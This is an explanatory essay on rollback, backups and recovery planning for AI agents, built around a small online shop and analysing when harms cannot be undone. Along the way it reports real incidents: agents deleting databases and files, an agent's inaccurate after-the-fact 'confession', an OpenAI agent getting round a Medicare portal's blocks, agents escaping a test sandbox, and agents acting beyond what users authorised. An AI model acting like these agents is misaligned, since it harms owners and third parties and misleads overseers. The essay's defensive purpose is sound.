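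Keeping a backup beside the original is risky because an agent can delete both by accident. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an agent that was cleaning up a test folder when it followed links to a developer's working files and deleted about 48,000 files. It also destroyed the older versions that Git had stored on the same computer. Git could still list thousands of filenames but could no longer recover their contents, so a list of backups doesn't prove that anyone can restore them. The story comes from a single Reddit post, since deleted.

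Separate credentials can still leak, and the owner can delete a backup by mistake. Some storage services let the shop lock a backup for a fixed period, during which nobody can change or delete it. Some settings allow an administrator to shorten that period, so the shop should choose one that doesn't. While a backup is locked, the shop can't remove a customer's details from it if she asks for them to be erased. The shop needs to keep a separate list of these requests so that it can erase the details again after a restore.

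Locking old copies doesn't stop an agent from switching off the program that makes new ones. The backup company should alert the owner if the nightly copy fails to arrive or is much smaller than the last one.

How long to keep each copy depends mainly on the detection lag. Let D be the longest detection lag the shop wants to survive, I the interval between copies, and R the time it needs to start a restore after discovering the mistake. The newest copy without the mistake may already be as old as I when the agent makes the mistake, so the shop must keep every copy for at least

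D + I + R.

Suppose the owner checks refunds against her accounts once a month, the shop makes a copy every night, and she might need three days to react. She then needs 31 + 1 + 3 = 35 days of copies, each locked for all 35 days. The hosting company's seven days of copies would cover only mistakes she discovers within three days.

The owner has to know when the mistake happened to choose the right backup, so the log of the agent's actions must also be somewhere the agent can't edit it. A log on the same volume as the database would disappear with the database. Crane could rebuild bookings because the payment company's records, the calendars and the emails were stored elsewhere.

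An agent's own account of an incident can't replace a log. The agent at Replit was wrong about whether a rollback was possible. The PocketOS agent wrote what Crane calls a confession, listing the rules it had broken and saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, when asked, and the explanation may not reflect what led to the action. In the July case, however, the agent reported the loss promptly and correctly. The owner can't tell from the text alone whether a report is accurate, so she should check the backups through her separate login.

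Backups looked lost in Railway's own interface when Railway could still recover the data. The owner should therefore contact the hosting company before giving up on newer data, and avoid overwriting anything in the meantime.

### Setting targets for recovery

Engineers use two measures to describe how good a recovery has to be. The recovery point objective is the largest amount of recent work a business is prepared to lose, measured in time. The recovery time objective is the longest it is prepared to wait for a restored system.

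Suppose the shop receives 60 orders a day and copies its database at 2 a.m. If the agent deletes the database at 1 a.m., the shop loses 23 hours of work, or about 57 orders. With hourly copies, it would lose at most an hour of work, or about two or three orders. The shop can set different targets for different data.

| Data | Recovery point objective | Recovery time objective | What the shop needs |
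|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and customer records | 1 hour | 4 hours | Hourly copies at the backup company |
| Website files | 24 hours | 4 hours | Nightly copies |
| Log of refunds and emails | No loss | 24 hours | An outside log that records each request before the shop sends it |

The owner can estimate whether four hours is realistic by adding up the steps. A 40-gigabyte backup takes 67 minutes to download at 10 megabytes per second. With 20 minutes to stop the agent and find the login, 20 to choose a copy, 30 to load the data and 30 to check it, the total is 2 hours 47 minutes. The estimate assumes someone can start immediately.

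PocketOS at first lost three months of work, but after about two days Railway had recovered all or nearly all of it. Cooper and Crane mention a recovery time of 30 minutes, but that counts only from when Cooper got involved, so it is a poor guide to how long a customer should expect to wait. Crane wants hosting companies to publish recovery times and commit to meeting them.

Neither measure includes the time it takes to notice a mistake. If the owner discovers one days later, she can meet the one-hour target only by repairing the damaged records, as described under checkpoints, instead of replacing the whole database.

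### A recovery drill

The shop can find out whether it meets its targets by making a mistake on purpose. It should do this in a full copy of the shop, with test payment keys and a mail server that delivers everything to a test inbox.

1. One person records the number of orders, their total value and the status of each, then marks forty orders as recalled for the wrong lamp and deletes three customer records. She notes the time and tells nobody what she has changed.
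2. Others place ten new orders, and an employee changes one of the forty marked orders to "returned". This is the later work that the recovery must preserve.
3. The shop's usual checks run as they would on any other day. The team records when somebody notices the problem. If nobody does by the end of the day, the detection test has failed, and the first person reveals the mistake so that the drill can continue.
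4. Another employee carries out the recovery, with only the written instructions and the separate backup login. The agent doesn't help. She restores a backup beside the damaged database and uses it to repair the affected records.
5. The team compares the result with the notes from step 1. The wrong marks should be gone, the three customers should be back, and the later work should be intact.
6. The team lists the residue, such as messages in the test inbox and refunds at the payment company's test service, and decides how it would deal with each in a real incident.

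The results might look like this.

| What the team measured | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice the mistake | 2 hours | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| Time to restore | 4 hours | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| Wrong marks removed, not counting the "returned" order | 39 | 39 |
| Deleted customers restored | 3 | 3 |
| New orders preserved | 10 | 9 |
| Employee's "returned" status | Kept | Kept |
| Unexpected residue | None | 40 emails telling customers about a recall |

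The shop met both time targets but failed the drill because it lost an order. The order may have arrived while the employee was switching databases, in which case the instructions should include pausing the checkout first. The forty emails went out because changing an order's status triggers a notice, which the owner needs to add to her inventory of the agent's tools.

Different mistakes test different parts of the recovery. Deleting the whole database tests the download and the login but hardly tests detection, since everyone notices. A wrong price on one product tests detection better because it may go unnoticed for weeks. In every drill, the shop should also try to delete the backups with the agent's credentials, because a new tool or token may have given the agent access since the last drill.

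### How little a few successes prove

Suppose a recovery fails with probability p, independently each time. The probability that n drills all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95 percent confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A team whose recoveries fail about 9.5 percent of the time still has a 5 percent chance of passing 30 drills in a row. This failure rate can be approximated as 3/n, where n is the number of drills, which gives 10 percent for 30 drills.

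| Drills, all successful | Failure rate still possible at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63 percent |
| 12 | 22 percent |
| 30 | 10 percent |
| 299 | 1 percent |

One failure in 30 drills would raise the limit to about 15 percent. At one drill a month, 30 drills would take the shop two and a half years, and 299 would take almost 25 years.

Software can do part of the work much faster. Every night, it could restore the latest backup to an empty database, count the orders and compare the total with the live shop. That would produce 299 tests in ten months, but they would show only that the backups load correctly, not whether anyone notices a mistake or whether the written instructions make sense to a tired employee.

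The calculation also holds only if the drills resemble real incidents. Thirty recoveries from the same deleted table are almost no evidence that the shop could recover from a wrong exchange rate that has spread through hundreds of prices. A failed drill is often more useful than another success, because the shop can fix the cause.

### What authorities ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Under the original text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, those people must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" of the system and stop it in a safe state.

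The requirement doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. An agent that edits a shop's website and issues refunds would probably not count as high-risk, but one used to screen the shop's job applicants could.

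Reversing an output is also easier than reversing its effects. An employer can withdraw a system's rejection of an applicant, but this helps her little if someone else already has the job. A participant in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on an EU forum, argues that Article 14 assumes there is still time to intervene. The participant says that a company should be able to prove a decision was still reversible when a person overrode it, and that most current software records only the override. This is not the European Commission's reading, but the shop could easily follow it by recording the end of the recovery window beside each approval or cancellation.

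The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST's) *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published in January, asks how far businesses already use "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" for agents' unwanted actions and sequences of actions. NIST included this question among those to prioritise for respondents who couldn't answer everything. Comments closed on 9 March. The answers will inform voluntary guidelines, according to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, and the request doesn't require anyone to offer an undo or test a backup.

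## Harms that rollback cannot reach

In the recovery drill, forty unexpected recall emails went to a test inbox, where the shop could delete them. In a real incident they would have reached customers, and even a perfect backup would have restored only the orders. Restoring a backup can't repair harm to people or to other organisations' systems, and it comes too late if nobody notices the harm until the last good copy is gone.

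### Information that someone has read

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. It broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, after the portal blocked its request for some information. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said that the agent "accessed both public and non-public files", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

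Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI later described the breach to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The agent had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or deleted data.

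Services Australia can delete the test file and repair the fault, but it can't make the files unread. Reading a file doesn't alter it, so backups from the day before and the day after the breach would differ only by the test file. OpenAI could still describe in September what the agent had read in June, so it must have kept records of the run, and these may include some of the files' contents.

The harm seems to have been small. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had seen only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Rollback cannot undo the reading of either kind of data, but exposing patient records would have been far more harmful. Marles also said the system had not been compromised in any way, though he probably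 meant Medicare as a whole, since OpenAI's email describes a server that carried out an intruder's commands.

The owner of leaked information can sometimes make it useless. If the shop's agent emails a stranger the key to the payment service, the shop can cancel the key within minutes. But if the agent emails him the customer list, the shop can only ask him to delete it and can't check whether he did.

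### Physical harm

An agent that acts only through software can still cause physical injury. Suppose the shop's agent edits the website and raises the maximum bulb wattage for a paper lamp from 25 to 60. A customer fits a 60-watt bulb, and the shade catches fire, burning the curtains and the customer's hand. The shop can restore the page in a minute and its insurer can pay for new curtains, but the hand will take weeks to heal and may scar.

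Waghmare and Sufi list changes to physical state under R3, the class for effects that are hard to recover from. This classification is reasonable for a parcel on the wrong van, which a driver can bring back, but a serious injury belongs in R4 because nobody can reverse it or fully make up for it.

In the recall of the wrong lamp, the danger comes from the agent's failure to email the people who own the lamp that overheats, so rollback has no action to reverse. The business owner can warn them when she discovers the mistake, but that doesn't help anyone whose lamp has already caught fire.

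### Other organisations' systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test sandbox and into Hugging Face's live systems, according to ITPro's article on the Medicare case, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026). OpenAI could not restore those systems from its own checkpoints.

An agent's operator usually shouldn't attempt the repair even if it could. If OpenAI had sent its agent back to delete the test file from the Medicare server, that would have been a second break-in and might have destroyed evidence. The system's owner has to do the repair and check the operator's account of what happened. Services Australia's analysts worked overnight to check OpenAI's report, and the government began a forensic investigation to find out which other systems the agent had affected.

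Even Devvret Rishi, whose company Rubrik sells a tool for rewinding agents' changes, told IT Brew that actions "outside of your four walls of control" are harder to undo.

### Promises that others have acted on

Suppose the agent offers an interior decorator 20 lamps at £30 each, when the real price is £40. She turns down another supplier's offer of £35, which then expires. Correcting the price in the shop's database doesn't bring that offer back.

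The shop could pay the decorator the £5 difference on each lamp, or £100 in total, which would leave her no worse off than if it had never sent the email. Or it could honour the £30 price, which would cost £200 and give her what the email led her to expect. Contract lawyers call the first remedy reliance damages and the second expectation damages. Which of them the shop owes, if any, depends on the law and the wording of the email. Both sums are easy to calculate because the decorator lost only money. If she has also promised her client delivery by Friday and loses the client, it will be much harder to work out what would make up for that loss.

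### Harms found after the window has closed

News of the Medicare breach took almost three months to reach the people who could repair the server. Information Age gives the dates, in Australian time, from documents the government tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
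| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the fault | 88 |

If the agent had altered the statistics, an agency that kept 35 days of backups, as the shop plans to, would have deleted its last good copy in late July, about seven weeks before OpenAI's email. The affected organisation's detection lag therefore includes the time the agent's operator takes to notify it. OpenAI told ITPro that it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is also asking why its own systems missed the breach.

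In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that one is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". A deadline could shorten the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but it would not shorten the time before OpenAI knew.

### Slow harms

Some mistakes are so small that nobody looks for them. CJ Combs, a consultant, told IT Brew about an agent that files job-completion forms for a cleaning company. The agent might overwrite a correct record with a wrong one, which could later affect payouts. Combs added a second agent that holds new records in a temporary store, where an employee can reverse a suspected overwrite.

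The shop could have a similar problem with refunds. Suppose it sells a membership that includes free returns, and its refund program deducts £4 for postage from everyone else's refunds. On 1 March, while tidying the customer database, the agent wrongly clears the "free returns" field for 300 members. Together, these members return about two items a day.

| Time until discovery | Refunds that are £4 short | What the shop has to do |
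|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 14 (£56) | Restore the fields from a backup and pay the missing £56 |
| 5 weeks | 70 (£280) | The same, just before the last good backup expires |
| 90 days | 180 (£720) | Work out from old payments who was a member, then pay the missing £720 |

The shop can easily correct any one of these refunds, but it is unlikely to notice them. Each refund matches the customer's record because the record itself is wrong. The refunds are also too small to trigger a limit on large refunds.

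Meanwhile the error affects people's decisions. Some members see the £4 charge and keep a lamp they would have returned, which leaves no trace in the refund records. Others let their membership lapse. The owner sees that returns are costing less than she expected and orders more stock. Paying the missing £720 does not reverse any of these decisions.

A weekly count of refunds with postage deducted would have exposed the mistake early. If the shop normally makes 42 refunds a week and deducts postage from 14 of them, the error raises that count to 28 in the first week. The shop could also have kept the old values. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends that an ordinary script make critical database changes and write an "undo file" with the original state. A file with 300 old values is small enough for the shop to keep for years.

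Unrelated errors can build up too. If the agent makes λ wrong edits a day and each goes unnoticed for an average of T days, the database contains about

N = λT

undiscovered errors at any time. For 50 edits a day, of which 1 percent are wrong, and an average of 60 days until discovery, N = 0.5 × 60 = 30. Restoring a backup from 60 days ago would remove most of the 30 errors, along with almost 3,000 good edits.

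### What the agent and others remember

Restoring the shop's database may not change what the agent remembers. Besides its current conversation, an agent may keep notes or a long-term memory for later tasks. Suppose it looked up one of the 300 members in April and noted that she pays for her own returns. After the owner corrects the database, the agent may rely on its note and charge her again. The owner therefore has to search the agent's memory for conclusions it drew from the bad data. Yu and colleagues' rollback system avoids some of these errors by leaving claims about the current state out of its notes.

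The owner can erase an agent's notes if she controls every copy. Information is much harder to erase if a developer has trained a model on the agent's conversations. It may then influence the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so there is no single entry to delete.

Wiping the agent's memory also does not erase what others remember. If the agent told a supplier that the shop would run out of lamps by Friday, the supplier can still use this to charge more. The restored agent no longer knows what it told the supplier, so the shop is in a weaker position than before the restore. Whoever negotiates next should therefore have access to the log of the agent's messages, which the shop already keeps out of the agent's reach.

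### Undone for whom?

Suppose a customer has £900 in her account and owes £700 in rent on the 3rd. On the 1st, the agent charges her £400 for a £40 lamp, which leaves her £500, so the rent payment fails. The shop refunds £360 on the 6th, which corrects its accounts, but her landlord has still had to wait for the rent and charges her a £25 late fee. With the right charge, she would have had £860 on the 3rd and paid on time.

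The mistake looks undone to the shop, but a fairer test is to compare each person's situation with what it would have been without the mistake. By that test, the customer is £25 worse off and may have lost some of her landlord's trust. The shop can pay the fee and write to the landlord, but only if the customer tells it what happened.

Waghmare and Sufi's R2 class is weak here because it counts an action as compensable if the "principal", the party whose power to recover they are assessing, accepts the remaining difference. Here that party is the shop, but the customer bears the loss. Before putting a payment in R2, the owner should ask whether the customer would accept the result too.

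If the agent announces the wrong recall on social media and the owner deletes the post after three minutes, later visitors never see it, but anyone who already read it still knows what it said and may have taken a screenshot. A view count of zero would suggest that nobody read the post but would not prove it, because other programs may have copied it.

Recalling an email that nobody has opened comes closest to a real undo. The shop might be able to recall a message to one of its own employees, since it controls the mailbox. It would have to check that no phone displayed the first line, no rule forwarded the message, and no AI assistant summarised it. If none of these happened, nobody is worse off. But the owner couldn't have known that when the agent asked to send the email, so she was right to treat sending it as irreversible.

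### What to rely on instead

When a harm can't be undone, the owner has to prevent it. Withholding access works best against disclosure, because an agent can't leak data it can't read. The shop's agent needs order numbers and amounts to issue refunds, but not customers' home addresses. After the Medicare breach, the responsible minister asked for the old portal's data to move to a better-protected government platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

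Requiring approval before an agent acts suits promises, because a person can usually judge a promise by reading it. Combs added a confirmation step to a scheduling agent, so that it shows the proposed meeting before booking it. The shop could likewise require approval for any email that states a new price or delivery date.

Limits on amounts can contain losses that add up. If the agent can refund at most £200 a day and the owner finds mistakes within seven days, a mistake can cost at most £1,400 in refunds. A limit on the number of emails does little to prevent disclosure, since one email can contain the whole customer list. To reduce that risk, the shop should limit how many records the agent can look up.

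All these controls can fail, and then the outcome depends on whether the agent refrains from acting. The Medicare portal blocked the agent's access, but Albanese said the agent "found a way around those blocks". The agent was also an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. If it had stopped at the blocks and reported that it couldn't get the figures, the government's files would have stayed private.

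## How far recoverability can replace a more reliable agent

A more careful agent prevents some harms that no backup can repair, but it may also be slower or more expensive, and even the best agents make mistakes. A business could instead keep the agent it has and spend the money on checkpoints, staging and recovery drills. Engineers faced a similar choice about servers around 2000, between building machines that failed less often and learning to repair them faster.

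### Recovery-oriented computing

Patterson, Brown and colleagues (2002), in *Recovery Oriented Computing*, proposed treating hardware faults, software bugs and operators' errors as facts of life, and concentrating on repair. Their measure of success was availability, the share of time that a system works. If MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to recovery, availability is

A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR).

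A server that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair is available 99 percent of the time, and so is one that runs for 100 hours between failures and takes one hour to repair. Availability depends only on the ratio of running time to repair time, so repairing ten times as fast makes up for failing ten times as often.

*Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (Fox, 2002) adds that repair times are easier to check than times between failures. Disk makers quoted 120 years between failures, which hardly any customer could verify, but anyone can time a repair. Several short failures may also do less damage than one long failure with the same total downtime. In April 2002 eBay had a 280-minute outage. A six-minute outage every week would have added up to about the same downtime over a year, but each would have affected far fewer users and probably stayed out of the news.

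The comparison between servers and agents is imperfect. People usually notice when a server stops, and its downtime ends with the repair. An agent that has refunded the wrong customers keeps running as usual, and the refunds remain after somebody corrects the agent. Its recovery time therefore has to include the time needed to notice the mistake and clean up after it.

Two of the same researchers, Brown and Patterson (2001), had already written in *Embracing Failure* that they wanted systems not only to recover quickly but also to detect failures before they spread, test their repair procedures during normal operation, and tolerate further errors during a repair. They saw recovery as supplementing well-tested software and spare hardware, which would still prevent most failures.

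### What recovery is worth

For agents, the amount of harm is a better measure than the amount of downtime. Let N be the number of actions an agent takes and p the share that are wrong. Of these mistakes, people can undo a share r, and they discover a share d of the reversible ones in time. If a lasting mistake costs H and undoing one costs c, the expected loss is

L = N × p × [(1 − r)H + r(1 − d)H + r·d·c].

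The three parts in the brackets are irreversible mistakes, reversible mistakes that nobody finds in time, and the work of undoing the rest.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and gets 1 percent of them wrong. Each mistake costs $20 if it can be undone and $5,000 if it can't. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of tool calls are irreversible, so a starting estimate for r, the share of mistakes that can be undone, is 99.2 percent.

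| Recovery | Irreversible mistakes | Missed mistakes | Cost of undoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $0 | $0 | $500,000 |
| r = 99.2%, d = 95% | $4,000 | $24,800 | $1,880 | $30,680 |
| r = 99.2%, d = 99% | $4,000 | $4,960 | $1,960 | $10,920 |
| r = 99.2%, d = 100% | $4,000 | $0 | $1,980 | $5,980 |
| r = 90%, d = 99% | $50,000 | $4,500 | $1,780 | $56,280 |

With 99 percent detection, the average mistake costs about $109 instead of $5,000, so the agent could make about 46 times as many mistakes before the business lost as much as it would without recovery. This strong case for recovery depends on r. If a tenth of the mistakes are irreversible, as in the last row, the agent could make only about nine times as many.

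Even with perfect detection, the business loses about $6,000, two thirds of it from irreversible mistakes. Better monitoring can't reduce that part, but halving the agent's error rate would halve every part of the loss.

The calculation also gives every mistake the same cost. If each irreversible mistake cost $500,000 instead of $5,000, the 0.8 irreversible mistakes expected in the example would cost $400,000. The total at 99 percent detection would be about $407,000, compared with $896,000 without recovery, so recovery would save a little over half of the loss instead of 98 percent.

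### Decisions with low stakes

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions an AI system makes, so that only its average behaviour over a long time matters. The system may behave badly for a while, provided its developers can retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

His formal definition uses two quantities. The first, ρ, is the largest difference a single decision can make, including its later consequences, if the system makes only good decisions from then on. The second, k, is the delay before the developers have trained the system on the results of a decision, counted in decisions. Over T decisions, the goal is for the system's total performance to fall short of a well-aligned system's by no more than

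O(ρk√T),

where O means "up to a constant factor". Leaving out that factor, suppose ρ is $50 and k is 10. Over 10,000 decisions the limit is $50,000, or $5 per decision. Over a million decisions it is $500,000, or only 50 cents per decision, because the square root grows more slowly than the number of decisions. But if a single decision could cost $5 million, the limit over a million decisions would be $50 billion, which is useless to any business.

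Rollback helps by lowering ρ, since little is lost beyond the effort of reversal when somebody promptly reverses a decision. Quicker feedback lowers k. Neither is enough without an accurate way to score decisions, which Christiano considers the main difficulty. His argument also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control away from people. The mathematical guarantee holds only for learning problems simpler than training neural networks, though he expects something similar to hold for neural networks too.

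Low-stakes settings are not necessarily safe either. Christiano describes a world where every big change takes thousands of small steps, and AI still does great harm because people don't understand the steps. The shop's members who were each charged £4 for postage are a small example. No single refund mattered much, but nobody was keeping count of them.

### Traps

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, has a measure of how expensive such trials can be. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, describe an environment as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another with certain probabilities. The environment's diameter is

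D = max over s, s′ of (min over π of E[T(s′ | π, s)]).

Here E[T(s′ | π, s)] is the average number of steps it takes to get from state s to state s′ under a plan π. The diameter D is the largest of these averages across all pairs of states, when each pair uses its fastest plan. If the shop needs one step to correct a wrong price but 30 steps to restore a broken website, its diameter is at least 30.

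The diameter D matters because a learner has to try actions that may turn out badly. In an earlier version of the paper, Auer, Jaksch and Ortner explain that a poor choice can take the learner to a bad part of the environment, and returning may take about D steps. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so the detour can reduce the total reward by up to about D. In an environment with S states and A actions, their learning algorithm earns at most about DS√(AT) less reward over T steps than the best possible plan. They also prove that every algorithm falls short by at least about √(DSAT) in some environments.

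Suppose the agent can publish the customer list. No plan leads back to the state in which nobody has read it. A single trap of this kind makes the diameter infinite and the upper limit uninformative, however easily the shop can reverse everything else.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The agent can find out which is which only by choosing one, and it can't undo that choice.

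Some learning theory avoids the problem by comparing the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. An agent stuck in a bad state where nothing it does makes any difference then counts as performing perfectly. A shop would make the same mistake if it judged a leak only by how well it had responded.

Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. The trap remains, but the agent can avoid it without trying it first. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), shows that in general an algorithm that doesn't ask constantly is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's.

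The later paper extends this result to agents that also have to do useful work, provided that what they learn in one situation applies to similar ones. Progress can be very slow. If n numbers describe a situation, the guaranteed limit on the total loss over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For n = 10, ignoring constants, the limit on the average loss per step falls by a little less than half over a million steps. Real agents may learn much faster than guaranteed, but a business can't count on it.

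### The substitution argument

A business might conclude that it doesn't need a more reliable agent if it can undo nearly everything the present one does. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Mistakes are no more common among irreversible actions than among reversible ones.
2. Someone finds nearly all the reversible mistakes in time.
3. Undoing a mistake is cheap and works.
4. The agent doesn't interfere with detection or recovery.

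Waghmare and Sufi don't make this argument for their reversibility classes, which they don't intend to replace judgements about an action's severity or authorisation. The premises are still worth testing because each describes something a business can improve.

### Where mistakes fall

The 99.2 percent figure is the share of calls that are reversible, but the formula needs the share of mistakes that are reversible. The two shares could differ a good deal. An agent can run its edited code and fix what fails, but it can't test a refund on a customer. But both the agent and its owner may take more care over refunds.

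Anthropic's internal log of misbehaviour by its coding agents gives some reason for concern. It includes cases where agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. These actions are harder to reverse than an ordinary file edit. But a log of notable incidents overrepresents serious cases, so we can't use it to estimate how often they occur.

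People also seem to supervise complex tasks less closely. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get longer.

Recovery can still help with irreversible mistakes, even though it can't repair them, by leaving fewer actions that need careful review. In the example, only about 80 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible, few enough for a person to read carefully. If 10 of the 100 mistakes fell among those 80 actions, one in eight would be wrong, and an attentive reviewer would probably notice soon. The business can then require approval for the worst kinds of action or stop using the agent for them.

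### Mistakes that repeat

After a rollback, the agent usually tries again. A random slip is unlikely to happen twice, but a misunderstanding may survive every retry. Let q be the probability that a retry contains another mistake. If the check catches each faulty attempt with probability d, the chance that a faulty attempt eventually gets through is

m = (1 − d) / (1 − dq).

With d = 0.99 and q = 0.01, this is about 1 percent. With q = 0.9, it is about 9 percent, because the agent gets many more chances to produce something that passes. So retrying until an attempt passes tends to let through the mistakes that the check can't detect. The formula gives too high a figure when the attempts are identical, since a check that catches a mistake once will probably catch it again, but a language model often varies its attempts.

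Notes about earlier failures can lower q, which is one likely reason for AgentRewind's gains. The software can also limit the number of attempts. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent looks for a safer route when an automatic check blocks an action. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Anthropic's software stops the agent and prompts the user.

When mistakes share a cause, a business may miss all of them at once. In the lamp recall, one wrong model number led to 120 wrong changes. Suppose the roughly 99 reversible mistakes in the example share a cause, and the business either finds them all or misses them all. At 95 percent detection, the average loss from missed mistakes is still $24,800, but it now comes from a 5 percent chance of losing $496,000. A loss that large could bankrupt a business that would easily survive five separate losses of $5,000.

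The shop can reduce this risk by releasing actions in small batches. If it sends five of the forty recall emails and waits an hour, a puzzled reply from a customer who owns a different lamp may reveal the mistake before the other 35 go out.

### Whether anyone notices

Detection rates of 95 or 99 percent are ambitious. Anthropic reported that only 13.6 percent of testers in the experiment described earlier refused a clearly dangerous command. That experiment tested approval before an action rather than discovery afterwards, but it suggests that a business shouldn't assume its employees will notice nearly everything.

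Automatic checks also miss mistakes. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its auto mode on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had flagged the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

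A check before the action is still valuable because it reduces every part of the loss, including the irreversible part. If such a check stopped 83 percent of the mistakes in the example, the loss at 99 percent detection would fall from about $10,900 to $1,900. At the 0.4 percent false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured on ordinary calls, it would also block about 40 correct actions. The $1,900 figure assumes that the mistakes the check misses are no harder to find later than the others. They may well be harder to find, since a harmful action that looks authorised can mislead people too.

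### People who check less

An undo button may make people less attentive. Researchers use the term risk compensation for people's tendency to take more risks when they feel protected, as when a driver goes faster because he is wearing a seat belt.

Direct evidence about undo and AI agents is scarce. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

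That interpretation is plausible, but the data don't show whether being able to undo mistakes influenced the change. People may instead have learned that the agent is usually right. Many of their interruptions also had little to do with danger. About a third supplied technical information or corrections, and 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting an agent also can't recall an email it has already sent.

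Product designers deliberately rely on recoverability in place of some checks. Anthropic says Claude can edit files inside a project in auto mode without the automatic check, partly because users can review the edits through version control. This is sensible for files whose earlier versions are saved in Git, but it gives less protection to files that Git has never recorded.

The formula shows how much an owner can reduce her attention before recovery tools no longer make up for it. Suppose she has no undo but stops 90 percent of mistakes before they take effect, leaving a loss of $50,000. If she then installs recovery tools and stops reviewing, with r at 99.2 percent, she is better off only if she discovers more than about 91 percent of reversible mistakes in time. If a tenth of the mistakes are irreversible, they alone cost her $50,000, so she cannot come out ahead even if she discovers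 all the others in time.

However, few reviewers are likely to stop 90 percent. If the reviewer did no better than Anthropic's testers, the owner would lose $432,000, and relying on recovery instead would be only slightly worse. The owner can also keep requiring approval for irreversible actions and drop the requirement only for actions she has successfully undone in a drill.

### What undoing really costs

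The $20 per correction in the example might cover running a prepared command and checking the result. But undoing a mistake could take an employee a day if it has spread to hundreds of prices, or if a restore would erase other people's work. At $500 per correction, the loss at 99 percent detection would rise from $10,900 to about $58,000, most of it spent on corrections.

Recovery can also fail. *Recovery-oriented computing* (Candea, Brown and colleagues, 2004) therefore recommends several lines of defence. Even 30 successful recoveries in a row don't rule out a 10 percent failure rate, as the discussion of drills showed. If one in ten recoveries in the example failed, and each failure left all the harm unrepaired, the loss would be about $60,000.

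Finding mistakes sooner reduces both costs, because a recent mistake has affected fewer records and the business has more copies to restore from. The business can also automate the most common corrections. *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, a summary of the Stanford and Berkeley project, points out that 99.999 percent availability allows only about five minutes of downtime a year, too little for a person to take part in every operational decision. Correcting an agent's mistakes is less suited to full automation, because somebody often has to judge what the customer would accept.

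### Accident and intent

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent is only careless. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. An overeager agent tries to help but exceeds its authority, for example by using a password it found. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. An attacker can hijack an agent through prompt injection. A misaligned agent may pursue a goal of its own.

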